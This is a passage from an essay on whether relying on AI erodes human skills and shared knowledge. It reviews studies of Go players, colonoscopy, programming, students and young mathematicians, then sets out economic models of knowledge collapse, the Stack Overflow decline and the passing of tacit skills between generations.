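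If an AI advised every government for 300 years without a serious mistake and then asked to have the final say permanently, someone who values control only for what it brings would eventually have to agree. A person who values control for its own sake could be grateful for the advice and still refuse.

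## Whether people keep their skills when machines do better

People who argue about handover mostly assume that relying on capable machines will make people less capable. Sceptics doubt this, because people have been giving up skills to their tools for thousands of years and have usually spent the time they saved learning something else.

### Writing, calculators and notebooks

The worry that tools weaken people's skills is at least as old as Plato. In his dialogue *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who objects to the invention of writing because people who rely on it will stop exercising their memories. The king was partly right, since few people today could recite a long epic by heart. But writing also let people do things that memory alone could hardly manage, such as checking a long proof line by line.

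Pocket calculators caused similar alarm. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies of calculators in schools. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally got better at pencil-and-paper arithmetic, except in fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where calculators seemed to hold the average pupil back.

The philosopher Andy Clark denies that people lose anything when a good tool takes over. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), he and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would remember it. They argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. By the same reasoning, a programmer who works with an AI system could count as more skilled than before, because the system is part of her.

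But Otto owns his notebook, always carries it and wrote the entries himself. A company can change its chatbot overnight or raise the price. Clark's argument is therefore most convincing for tools that people control, while enfeeblement is a worry about what happens when people rely on tools they don't control.

Another weakness of the historical comparison is that accounts of earlier technologies assume people will keep forming new skills in the usual way, however disruptive the technology (*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, 2026). A pupil with a calculator still has to work out what to multiply, but a chatbot can do that too and then write up the answer.

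### Go players after AlphaGo

Board games are a closer comparison because the machine does the whole task better than any person. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) notes that chess is thriving decades after computers overtook the best players. For Go, researchers have also measured how well people play.

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that the quality of professional play, which had changed little for 66 years, rose clearly after 2016. The study examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, it used another superhuman program, KataGo, to simulate 10,000 game patterns, and compared the player's chance of winning after the actual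 move with the chance after the program's preferred move.

Players also became more inventive. Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence missing from all earlier games in their data. Such moves tend to come later as more games are recorded, but after 2016 they started to come earlier. The new moves also improved in quality. Before superhuman programs, they scored about 0.61 points lower on the quality index than familiar moves. Afterwards the difference was only 0.09, even though familiar moves had improved by 0.60.

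Memorising the program's moves can't fully explain the professionals' improvement, because about 60% of their moves differed from the program's choice, and those improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and by that point almost every game had become one nobody had played before. Players also responded better when an opponent made a move the program wouldn't have recommended.

The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, and it covers only the first 60 moves of each game. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with any simple claim that people get worse once machines beat them. The rules of Go limit how far this lesson applies. A professional can't let a program play for her in a tournament, so she uses it mainly as a coach, whereas an accountant can have software do the accounts.

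Not everyone stayed interested in Go, even as play improved. Lee said AlphaGo had made him realise he must study Go more, but he retired in 2019, explaining that even if he became the best player in the world, there would still be an opponent he couldn't defeat.

Competitive programming can have looser rules. Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, doesn't enforce any limit on AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 of its users from 2018 to 2025 and looks for signs in their practice records that AI was replacing their own work. Among most users, those with stronger signs improved more slowly. This was not true of users who had qualified for two elite student competitions, where contestants can't use AI. The paper's explanation is that these competitions admit people who used AI to practise more and exclude those who used it to practise less. The prospect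 of a contest without AI may also give students a reason to practise, but the records don't show how much.

### Doctors who worked with AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of how doctors performed without the software once it had become routine. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 1,443 unassisted procedures by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, some in the three months before the software arrived and the rest in the three months after. The share of procedures in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

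If the software caused the drop, about six in every hundred patients left with an adenoma their doctor would previously have found. But the study didn't assign patients at random. If doctors tended to use the software for the patients most likely to have growths, those they examined without it would have had fewer to find. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for some differences between patients, but they could adjust only for what the hospitals recorded.

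A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. Among the six experienced doctors, it went from 28.3% to 26.7%, then to 27.2%. Neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

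The two studies tested different things. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be real but temporary. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to rely on the software, since it didn't help them find more growths. The less experienced Norwegians were still learning, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

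The Polish and Norwegian figures conflict less than the headlines suggest, because a modest loss would fit both. The Polish data are compatible with a fall of between 11% and 47% in the odds of finding an adenoma. For the experienced Norwegians, the range runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, on a slightly different measure.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues that is closer to the Polish one. Over three years, doctors who had started using the software maintained their detection rates when they worked without it, and the best of them improved faster. They might have improved anyway with three more years of practice. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even found that trainees who learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study used past records of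 only six people. The evidence for lasting deskilling in colonoscopy is thin, leaving aside how readily doctors accept the software's mistakes.

### Skills that never form

A beginner who uses AI from the start may never acquire the skill an experienced doctor has, and a before-and-after comparison wouldn't detect this because the beginner had no skill to lose.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with an unfamiliar software library. Half had an AI assistant that could produce the complete answer. All then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood the library's main ideas, could read code that used it and could find mistakes. The AI group scored 17% lower. It also didn't finish the programs significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions for the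 assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the 26 AI users into six groups by how they had worked. Those who handed the whole job to the assistant averaged 39% on the quiz, and those who repeatedly asked it to fix their errors averaged 24%. Those who let it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. Questioning the assistant may help people learn, but the groups averaged only about four people each, and because people chose their own methods, the more curious programmers might have done better whatever they did.

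The main result is more reliable, because Shen and Tamkin assigned the assistant at random. They think the group without it learned more by running into errors and solving them. Both researchers did the work at Anthropic, which sells AI for programming and would not have wanted this result. But the study covered only one library, and the researchers told participants to work as fast as possible and quizzed them immediately afterwards.

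A widely reported study of essay writers provides much weaker evidence. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had three groups of 18 people write essays over three sessions. One group used a chatbot, one used a search engine and one used no tools, while sensors on the scalp recorded their brains' electrical activity. Eighteen people came back for a fourth session, in which those who had used the chatbot wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used the chatbot. Kosmyna and colleagues reported that the chatbot group had the weakest connections between brain regions and was worst at quoting from its own essays, and that these effects hadn't fully gone away when people from that group wrote unaided.

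In *Commentary on Kosmyna*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that the study needed about 159 people. They also found that the Kosmyna paper reports one result from the fourth session in opposite directions on different pages, and that it doesn't explain how the researchers chose which of a great many statistical comparisons to run. Weaker connections could reflect a change of strategy or low motivation rather than less thought.

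People don't remember sentences they didn't write, which explains the result about quoting more simply than damage to the brain does. The search-engine group also had help, but quoted as well as the people with no tools. None of this shows that anyone became worse at writing.

### Giving up sooner

Russell worries about the will to learn as well as the ability. Liu, Christian and colleagues tried to measure both in a group of trials, published in April 2026 as *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 Americans online, and about half worked through a series of problems with an AI assistant that supplied correct answers on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to work on alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they solved.

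| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group / others | Skipped: AI group / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment by Liu and colleagues was flawed because it excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, a rule that anyone with the assistant could get past by copying. More people who were bad at fractions therefore stayed in the AI group. The second experiment, the largest of the three, used a test beforehand instead, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping could then have been due to chance, so the second experiment didn't clearly confirm that AI makes people give up.

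The effect seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had no assistant. All these groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but people chose whether to ask for answers or hints, and those in a hurry may have both asked for answers and skipped more problems. The pattern still fits an earlier trial in which an AI tutor that withheld answers did less harm than one that gave them. It also fits *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles in which people learned less when help replaced their own reasoning.

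Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people think a problem should take, so that ordinary effort begins to feel excessive. If so, each use of AI would make the next more tempting. But their sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, and they tested people immediately. The participants may simply have been annoyed at losing a helpful assistant in the middle of a badly paid online survey.

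### What happens to students

There are more studies of AI in schools, and they run longer, but few can separate cause from effect. For a November 2026 review, Stanford University researchers found that only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their database on AI in education could do so. Susanna Loeb, one of the reviewers, compared asking whether AI is good for learning to asking whether paper is. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice problems than when it did their work, though neither use helped consistently.

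EdexLive's *Stanford University review questions AI's role in student learning* (2026) describes one study in the review that used data from an American maths practice website. Students there can easily paste a question written in words into a chatbot, but questions about graphs are harder to paste. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on written questions than on graph questions. In supervised tests, their results on written questions fell relative to their results on graph questions. A general decline in schooling, such as one after the pandemic, should have affected both.

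Three economists tracked 27,000 pupils aged 12 to 18 in China, about 80% of whom used AI. Hindustan Times' *Does AI stop children from learning?* reports that after six months the users' homework marks had risen by 18% and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. In exams they scored 20% below classmates who hadn't used AI. The loss was mostly among pupils who rushed, and those who used AI but spent as long as before lost little. Pupils decided for themselves whether to use AI and whether to hurry, so part of the gap may come from existing differences between them rather than from AI.

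The same article describes an experiment that found the reverse. Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes of Middlebury College had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic with or without a chatbot. The chatbot users scored higher, and still did a week later.

The PISA tests of 2025 covered 760,000 students in 91 countries. Digital Trends' *Students who use AI every day may be falling behind* reports that daily AI users did worst, by up to 28 points in science, but that students who used it once or twice a week did better than those who never used it. This is only a correlation, and students who are already struggling may turn to AI most often.

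Students are also poor judges of whether AI is helping them. More than 400 pupils at seven English secondary schools read history passages while using a chatbot, taking notes or doing both, and took a test three days later. Hofman reports in *How note-taking and AI reading aids could work together to support learning* that those who took notes remembered more than those who had only the chatbot, yet many pupils thought the chatbot had been more helpful. The test covered only the passages, so it didn't measure anything else they had learned by asking questions. Even so, the sceptics' case depends on people noticing when they are losing something they value, which many of these pupils failed to do.

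### Whether people still want to learn

Russell's premise that people learn mainly because they need the results is about motivation. It concerns the student who could learn but no longer sees the point. Studies of deskilling hardly test it, because a doctor can get out of practice while still wanting to be good at her job.

Mathematics in 2026 comes closer to testing whether people keep their skills when machines do better. In May, AI disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős, and more major results followed over the summer. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions, conducted between 17 September and 8 October. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous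 couple of months. According to figures that The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* took from the survey's charts, 9% had become more likely to stay, 77% felt less motivated to do research, and 10% felt more motivated.

Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to hundreds more open problems, so the mood may have worsened since. But Brandenberger and colleagues, who call the survey an informal temperature check, distributed it through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, and people upset about AI may have been keener to fill it in.

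The question about staying didn't mention AI, either, and young scientists have had other reasons to leave. In March 2025, well before these results, a third of the American biomedical researchers who had planned academic careers no longer expected to have one, according to Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026). They were concerned about government policy on research funding and foreign students. AI is the likelier reason for mathematicians to change their minds in the late summer of 2026, but it may not be the only one.

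Leaving a career is also different from ceasing to learn. A mathematician who takes a job at a bank may keep reading number theory in the evenings, while one who stays may publish AI proofs she doesn't understand. The survey's written answers include people moving towards learning and people moving away from it. One respondent often gets AI to explain papers step by step, feels this is "making me stupider", and finds it harder each time to go back to working things out. Another only ever wanted to know the answers and doesn't mind where they come from. A third compares AI to calculators, which never stopped anyone who wanted to understand mathematics from taking the time to.

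One doctoral student avoids AI altogether to become a better mathematician, and sees other students who use it publish more. Russell imagined people who stop learning because nobody needs what they know. This student wants to learn, but employers count papers, and students who learn slowly produce fewer of them.

Mathematicians had been more optimistic a few months earlier. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 of them at a congress in July. Many were hopeful, and even those who expected machines to overtake them argued that mathematics has purposes other than solving open problems. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was confident that AI would very soon surpass professionals at their current work, but he still advised students to keep learning because nobody knows how the world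 will turn out.

So the survey is good evidence that many young mathematicians are losing the wish to compete with AI at research, but much weaker evidence that they are losing interest in mathematics. Still, reaching the frontier of a mathematical field takes years of full-time study. Careers in mathematics pay for that study, and few people could manage it at weekends. Chess professionals can live on prizes, sponsorship and lessons because the public enjoys watching and playing the game, but proofs have no such audience. Russell's premise is therefore more plausible for this kind of knowledge than for chess.

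Computing shows the effect of job prospects on a larger scale. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a Stanford finding that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 has dropped by nearly 20% since late 2022. Students appear to have noticed the drop. In autumn 2025, 62% of the university departments that answered a survey by the Computing Research Association, an American academic body, reported fewer computing undergraduates. Computer science enrolment across the University of California fell by 3% in 2024 and 6% in 2025.

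AI is unlikely to be the only cause of the decline in computer science enrollment, since technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Most students who avoid computer science study something else, and the one University of California campus that escaped the decline, San Diego, had just introduced a degree in AI. These figures support Russell's claim that usefulness influences what people learn, but they don't show people giving up on learning, which would reduce interest in difficult subjects generally.

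People already in the profession may be learning different things from before. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and about 37% described using AI for work they couldn't do before. Another 12% described new kinds of work, such as building and directing AI agents. Sceptics of enfeeblement would predict these results. But the results rely on the developers' own accounts, and their employer sells AI. Being able to do more with a tool also doesn't show that a person could do more without it.

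### From a quarter of an hour to several generations

Short experiments can establish one link in Russell's argument. If researchers choose at random who gets AI, and that group later does worse alone than the group without it, AI is very probably the cause. The trials fairly consistently show that people tend to learn less from a task when a machine gives them the answer. But they are too short to show whether the effect builds up over years, wears off or leads people to change their habits. If the detection rate in the Polish hospitals kept falling by six percentage points every three months, the doctors would be finding no adenomas within a year. Nobody expects that, but a study lasting a few months can't show where the decline will stop.

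Experiments on single tasks also don't measure what people do with the effort they save. A fifteen-minute session is too short for them to learn anything else. Over ten years, an accountant who no longer adds up columns might become much better at spotting fraud, but a test of addition would show only that their arithmetic had got worse.

The most serious gap in these studies is that the doctors and programmers learned their professions largely before AI could do much of the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a "stock–formation gap", in which the data that companies and researchers collect about AI mostly show people using skills they already have, and reveal little about whether the next generation is forming its own. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. But even if younger workers weren't forming these skills, a country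 could rely on its older workers for thirty years while output rose every year, and it would look just like a country that had adapted well until those workers retired.

A society can also react in ways that the participants in an experiment can't. The US Navy largely stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s, because satellite navigation was easier and more accurate. In the 2010s it brought the training back, partly because it feared that an enemy could jam the satellites. This was fairly easy because some people in the service still knew how to teach it.

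## How sensible individual choices could erode shared knowledge

The US Navy could bring back celestial navigation because its commanders could order officers to learn it. Nobody gives such orders for most of what a society knows. Programmers, nurses and investors choose how much to learn, mostly with their own work in mind, but other people also benefit from what they pass on. Russell's tragedy of the commons concerns this benefit to others. A community builds shared knowledge from what its members learn, and if Russell is right, it could lose that knowledge even if nobody were lazy or short-sighted.

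### An example with 100 people

Suppose a community has 100 members, and studying takes each of them 3 points of effort. A member who studies gains 4 points by making better decisions. Each time someone studies, every member, including that person, also gains 0.05 points because knowledge spreads. Without AI, everyone studies, since 4 is more than 3, and each member nets 4 − 3 + 100 × 0.05 = 6 points.

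Then an AI adviser supplies 2 of the 4 points without any studying. A member who studies now gains only 2.05 points and still gives up 3, so nobody studies and each member nets 2. They would all be better off if everyone studied again, but anyone who did so alone would lose almost a point. A better adviser wouldn't solve the problem, because even one that supplied all 4 points would leave each member with 4 instead of the 6 they would have if everyone studied.

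The outcome depends on how much people learn from one another. In a community of ten, studying would net each member only 1.5 points, so the adviser's 2 points would be an improvement. With these figures, AI does harm only if more than 20 people share what they learn.

### The knowledge-collapse model

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, build a model in which shared knowledge can grow or decay over time. All three work at MIT, and Daron Acemoglu shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. Their model has these parts:

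- **A common state**, meaning facts that matter to everyone, such as how a disease works. It drifts at random, so old knowledge goes out of date.
- **A personal context**, meaning facts that matter to one person, such as a particular patient's symptoms.
- **Effort**, *e*, which costs *e*ᵅ/α, where α is greater than 1. It gives the person a private signal about their own context and gives the community a thin public signal about the common state.
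- **Shared knowledge**, *X*, which accumulates from everyone's public signals.
- **AI advice**, τ, which informs people about their own context but not about the common state.

*X* and τ measure precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. Each person has to guess both the common state and their own context, and a guess succeeds if it falls within one unit of the truth. A guess of precision *p* succeeds with probability *G*(*p*) = 2Φ(√*p*) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Knowing the context is worth nothing without the common state, as when a doctor records every symptom but doesn't understand the disease. A person's expected payoff is therefore

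*U* = (1 − *w*)·*G*(*X*) + *w*·*G*(*X*)·*G*(*Y*) − *e*ᵅ/α.

Here *w* is the share of the value that depends on getting both guesses right, and *Y* = *y*₀ + λ*e* + τ is the precision of what the person knows about their own context. That precision comes from what they know without trying (*y*₀), what they learn by effort (λ*e*) and what the AI tells them (τ).

### Why better advice reduces effort

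People add effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

*w*·λ·*G*(*X*)·*g*(*Y*) = *e*ᵅ⁻¹.

The term *g*(*Y*), the slope of *G*, is how much extra precision improves the chance of success, and it falls as precision rises. Someone whose precision is 1 judges their own situation correctly 68% of the time, and one more unit raises that to 84%. If AI has already brought their precision up to 4, they are right 95% of the time, and one more unit adds only 2 percentage points. Because the same amount of study now improves their chances far less, they study less.

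Shared knowledge has the opposite effect. Because *G*(*X*) multiplies the reward, people who know more in general gain more from studying their own case. An investor who understands bonds, for example, has more reason to work out how much risk she can afford. Nobody counts their own contribution to shared knowledge, since each person is one among a great many. Yet these contributions determine how much the next generation inherits:

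1/*X*ₜ₊₁ = *d* + 1/(*X*ₜ + μ*Ne*ₜ).

*N* is the number of people who pool what they learn, μ is how much each unit of effort adds to the pool, and *d* is how fast the common state drifts. Better advice reduces effort, so the next generation has less shared knowledge and therefore less reason to make an effort.

### When shared knowledge collapses

A steady state is a level of shared general knowledge that stays the same from one generation to the next. Zero is always a steady state, because people with no general knowledge gain nothing from studying their own case. The important question is whether a community with very little knowledge recovers or slides to zero.

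When *X* is small, *G*(*X*) is roughly proportional to √*X*. The condition for effort then implies that people choose effort in proportion to *X* raised to the power 1/(2(α − 1)), while offsetting the drift takes effort in proportion to *X*². If that power is greater than 2, which happens when α − 1 is less than 1/4, effort shrinks faster than the amount needed and the community slides to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that there are three cases:

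- If α − 1 > 1/4, there are two steady states, zero and a high one. A community that starts with any knowledge at all reaches the high one. Better advice lowers that level, but there is no trap.
- If α − 1 < 1/4 and the advice is less precise than a threshold τ*ᶜ*, zero and a high level are both stable. A tipping point lies between them, and communities that fall below it lose everything.
- If α − 1 < 1/4 and the advice is more precise than τ*ᶜ*, only collapse remains, however much the community knew at the start.

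The condition α − 1 < 1/4 means that people respond very strongly to incentives. If the reward for study falls by 10%, they cut their effort by more than a third.

### Why more accurate AI can leave people worse off

The table applies these equations to invented figures: 5 million people, α = 1.2, *d* = 0.25, and *w*, λ, μ and *y*₀ all equal to 1. It shows how often people are right in the long run if they start with plenty of shared knowledge. The tipping point uses the same scale as the third column.

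| Precision of AI advice | Right about own situation | Right about shared facts | Right about both | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 95% | 65% | under 0.1% |
| 1.25 | 87% | 93% | 81% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 89% | 90% | 80% | 6% |
| 1.75 | 90% | 83% | 75% | 15% |
| 2 | 92% | 0% | 0% | none |

AI helps a great deal at first. Once its advice is good, further improvements add little, while the loss of shared knowledge keeps growing. People are still right about shared facts more than half the time when the advice has a precision just below 2, but if the precision rises just above 2, they end up with no shared knowledge at all. Excellent advice about their own situation is then useless to them.

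Acemoglu and colleagues prove that long-run welfare peaks at a single level of precision in AI advice, provided people know a certain minimum about their own situation without effort. That level is always finite and, where shared knowledge can collapse, is below the threshold for collapse. It can even be zero, in which case any AI advice does harm in the long run.

In the model, pooling knowledge more widely always helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. Reducing the population in the example from 5 million to 5,000 would lower the precision at which collapse occurs from just under 2 to about 0.17. In very large communities, this threshold grows with the logarithm of the population, so squaring the number of people only doubles it.

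AI could also help people pool knowledge, for instance by summarising what thousands of engineers have learned. In one extension of the model, the effective size of the community grows exponentially as the AI becomes more precise. With α = 1.2, each extra unit of precision would have to multiply that size by at least about 12 to keep shared knowledge from eventually vanishing.

Other researchers have reached similar results with different assumptions. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a model by Baumann and colleagues in which an AI system becomes less useful as more people use it, and welfare can fall below its pre-AI level. It also describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people can learn from an AI system that tracks what the average person does. The simulation reproduced Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying doesn't make a population more successful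 on average. The paradox disappeared when people could learn for themselves after a copied answer failed.

### Limiting the accuracy of advice

The remedy in the model is to make AI advice less accurate by deliberately adding random noise. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes the policy as a temporary moratorium followed by a permanent cap. People have to study during the moratorium, which rebuilds shared knowledge until it is safely above the tipping point. The cap then keeps advice at the level of accuracy that is best in the long run. Even a complete ban won't restore shared knowledge in a community that has already fallen below the tipping point that applies without AI.

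The proof that this policy is best uses average welfare over an endless future, so what happens along the way doesn't affect the result. That includes worse treatment for patients during a ten-year moratorium, which a government would have to consider.

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) object that no company has a reason to make its own product worse, and that a country leading in AI has little interest in a cap on accuracy. Regulators would also struggle to specify accuracy, which has many dimensions, or to check it in other countries. Kallel and El Louadi think limits could work within particular professions, several of which already control how their members give advice, but they see more promise in helping people share knowledge.

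In the example of 100 people, capping the adviser at 1 point would make studying worth 3.05 points to the student, just enough to make it worthwhile. The community could instead charge every member 1 point and give the points to those who study. Everyone would then study and net 6 points, without anyone having to weaken the AI. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) proposes a tax on AI use instead, which would rise as people's unverified reliance on AI grows relative to their unaided ability. In Meng's model, people grow more relaxed during long periods without failures, while the danger builds, so the tax would have to rise when it seemed least necessary.

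### What happened to Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public, is the best-known real case. A programmer who works out why some code fails gets most of the benefit from fixing it, while writing up the answer mainly helps strangers.

PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) uses the site's own database to show that new monthly questions fell from a peak of 207,204 in March 2014 to 1,442 in July 2026. The yearly total had already fallen by 39% between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and many users blamed unfriendly moderators. It then dropped from about 1.3 million in 2022 to 109,000 in 2025. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that found a decline of about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites and to places with restricted access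 to ChatGPT. The comparison makes AI a likely cause of much of the early drop.

Basic questions disappeared fastest. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) estimated that advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8% of those about the programming language Python in the three years after ChatGPT came out, while basic ones fell to 6.7%. The paper concludes that complex knowledge persists, but the total number of questions was collapsing. If these shares held for the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 17,000 a month in 2022 to under 2,000 in December 2025.

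*Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research showing that the decline was concentrated among newer users. Some of them would presumably have become the experts who answer questions, and losing those future experts could matter more than losing beginners' questions, most of which already had an answer somewhere.

Stack Overflow's decline is good evidence that AI can stop people from sharing knowledge publicly, but so far it is weak evidence that programmers collectively know less. They may be working through the same problems in private chats and company documents, where researchers can't count them. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the model's most distinctive prediction is that AI advice itself will eventually get worse as the knowledge behind it shrinks. That hasn't happened in programming, where AI improved enormously while people left Stack Overflow.

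### People who would keep learning anyway

Everyone in the model is identical, lives for one period and studies only for the private reward. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real communities include older people whose main concern is to pass on what they know. Her example, from evolutionary anthropology, is grandmothers. In every human population studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age, and they remain productive. Good personal advice from an AI doesn't remove a grandmother's reason to teach. Robbins points out that even a few such people would keep shared knowledge from reaching zero.

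She is right about the mathematics, but a floor above zero could still be very low. The floor also needs maintaining, because people have to learn as students before they can become experienced elders.

People who enjoy learning would help for the same reason. Suppose 30 of the 100 people in the example enjoy studying so much that it is no burden, and they keep doing it. Everyone else then nets 2 + 30 × 0.05 = 3.5 points instead of 2. But 80 of the 100 would have to be enthusiasts for the rest to be as well off as they were without AI. Fewer might be enough if enthusiasts contribute far more than average, as a handful of volunteers do in many open-source software projects.

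The prediction of total collapse also depends on people cutting their effort very sharply, and Kallel and El Louadi stress that nobody has measured how much they do. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, so they are unlikely to stop learning because a machine is good at their job. Economists mostly find that people change their working hours by less than 1% when pay changes by 1%, whereas collapse requires a response of more than 4%. Effort in learning may fall more sharply than effort in paid work, since a pupil can stop thinking about an essay once a chatbot will write it. But collapse seems more likely in fields where nobody checks what people know than across a whole society. The milder result, that better advice reduces shared knowledge somewhat, doesn't need such a strong response.

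### When AI makes the discoveries

The basic model assumes that only people add to shared knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi call this the model's most vulnerable assumption and mention AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to biologists everywhere. They add that an AI assistant could help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so that each hour of human effort adds more to shared knowledge.

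The assumption looks even weaker now that AI has solved many open problems in mathematics. The solutions from 2026 are public, so any mathematician can build on them.

Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this in an extension with synthetic data, information that AI generates without human effort. This data adds a fixed amount to shared knowledge each period, so that knowledge can no longer stay at zero. In the example with 5 million people, an AI that added one unit of precision each period would keep people right about shared facts at least 79% of the time, however little they studied. They would then be better off with very accurate advice than with no AI.

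Acemoglu and colleagues expect such discoveries mainly where a computer can check the answer, as it can with a formal proof or a game of Go. Claims about how to run a school or calm a frightened patient are much harder to check, so human experience may remain the main source of knowledge in those areas for longer.

AI discoveries would also do less to address Russell's worry than to reduce the harm in the model. In the model, lost knowledge is harmful because people then make bad decisions, whereas Russell worries about a society in which machines make the decisions and make them well. Machine-made proofs would add to what people know only if some people still learned enough to read them.

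### How skills pass from experts to beginners

Much practical skill is never written down. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, studies tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and which people learn by working beside someone who has it. For example, a junior banker filling in spreadsheets gradually picks up how a senior colleague spots a bad deal.

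Ide's model has the overlapping generations that Robbins wanted. Beginners work for one period and become experts in the next, with their mentor's skill. Each active expert needs several beginners, so the best experts pass their skill on to several people and average skill rises. If an expert employs *n* beginners, long-run output grows by a factor of *n*ᶿ per generation, where θ is larger when outstanding experts are more common.

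Suppose machines take over some of the beginners' tasks, so that each expert needs only *n* − Δ of them. The output of this economy *t* generations later, divided by what it would have been without the change, is

(*m*/*h*)ᐞ × (1 − Δ/*n*)^−(1−θ) × (1 − Δ/*n*)^(θ*t*),

where the first exponent is Δ, and *m* and *h* are the productivity of machines and beginners. The first factor is the gain from faster machines. The second is the gain from less skilled experts, who can now hire the beginners that the best experts no longer need. Both gains are immediate and permanent. The third factor shrinks with every generation, because those beginners learn from worse mentors and later become worse mentors themselves.

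In Ide's numerical illustration (*n* = 1.7, Δ = 0.5, θ = 0.5), machines are twice as productive as beginners, and output immediately rises by 68%. By the third generation the advantage has gone, and by the fourth output is 16% lower than it would have been without the machines. The experts who automate gain from doing so, and no beginner loses a job. Beginners can't pay the best experts to keep training them, because they have no savings and can't borrow against skills they haven't yet acquired, so the market doesn't prevent the loss.

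Skill still grows in this illustration, only more slowly. But if AI saves experts enough time to supervise more beginners, or creates new work for beginners, the best skills spread faster. Ide cites a study in which companies that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to companies that didn't, but other studies find little or no effect. None of these studies yet tracks whom the displaced juniors learn from.

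Training can also decline without AI. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, suggests that knowledge has already collapsed in some British skilled trades, partly because employers have less reason to train workers who can easily leave. He gives no figures, but the incentive he describes is familiar.

### Whether lost knowledge can be recovered

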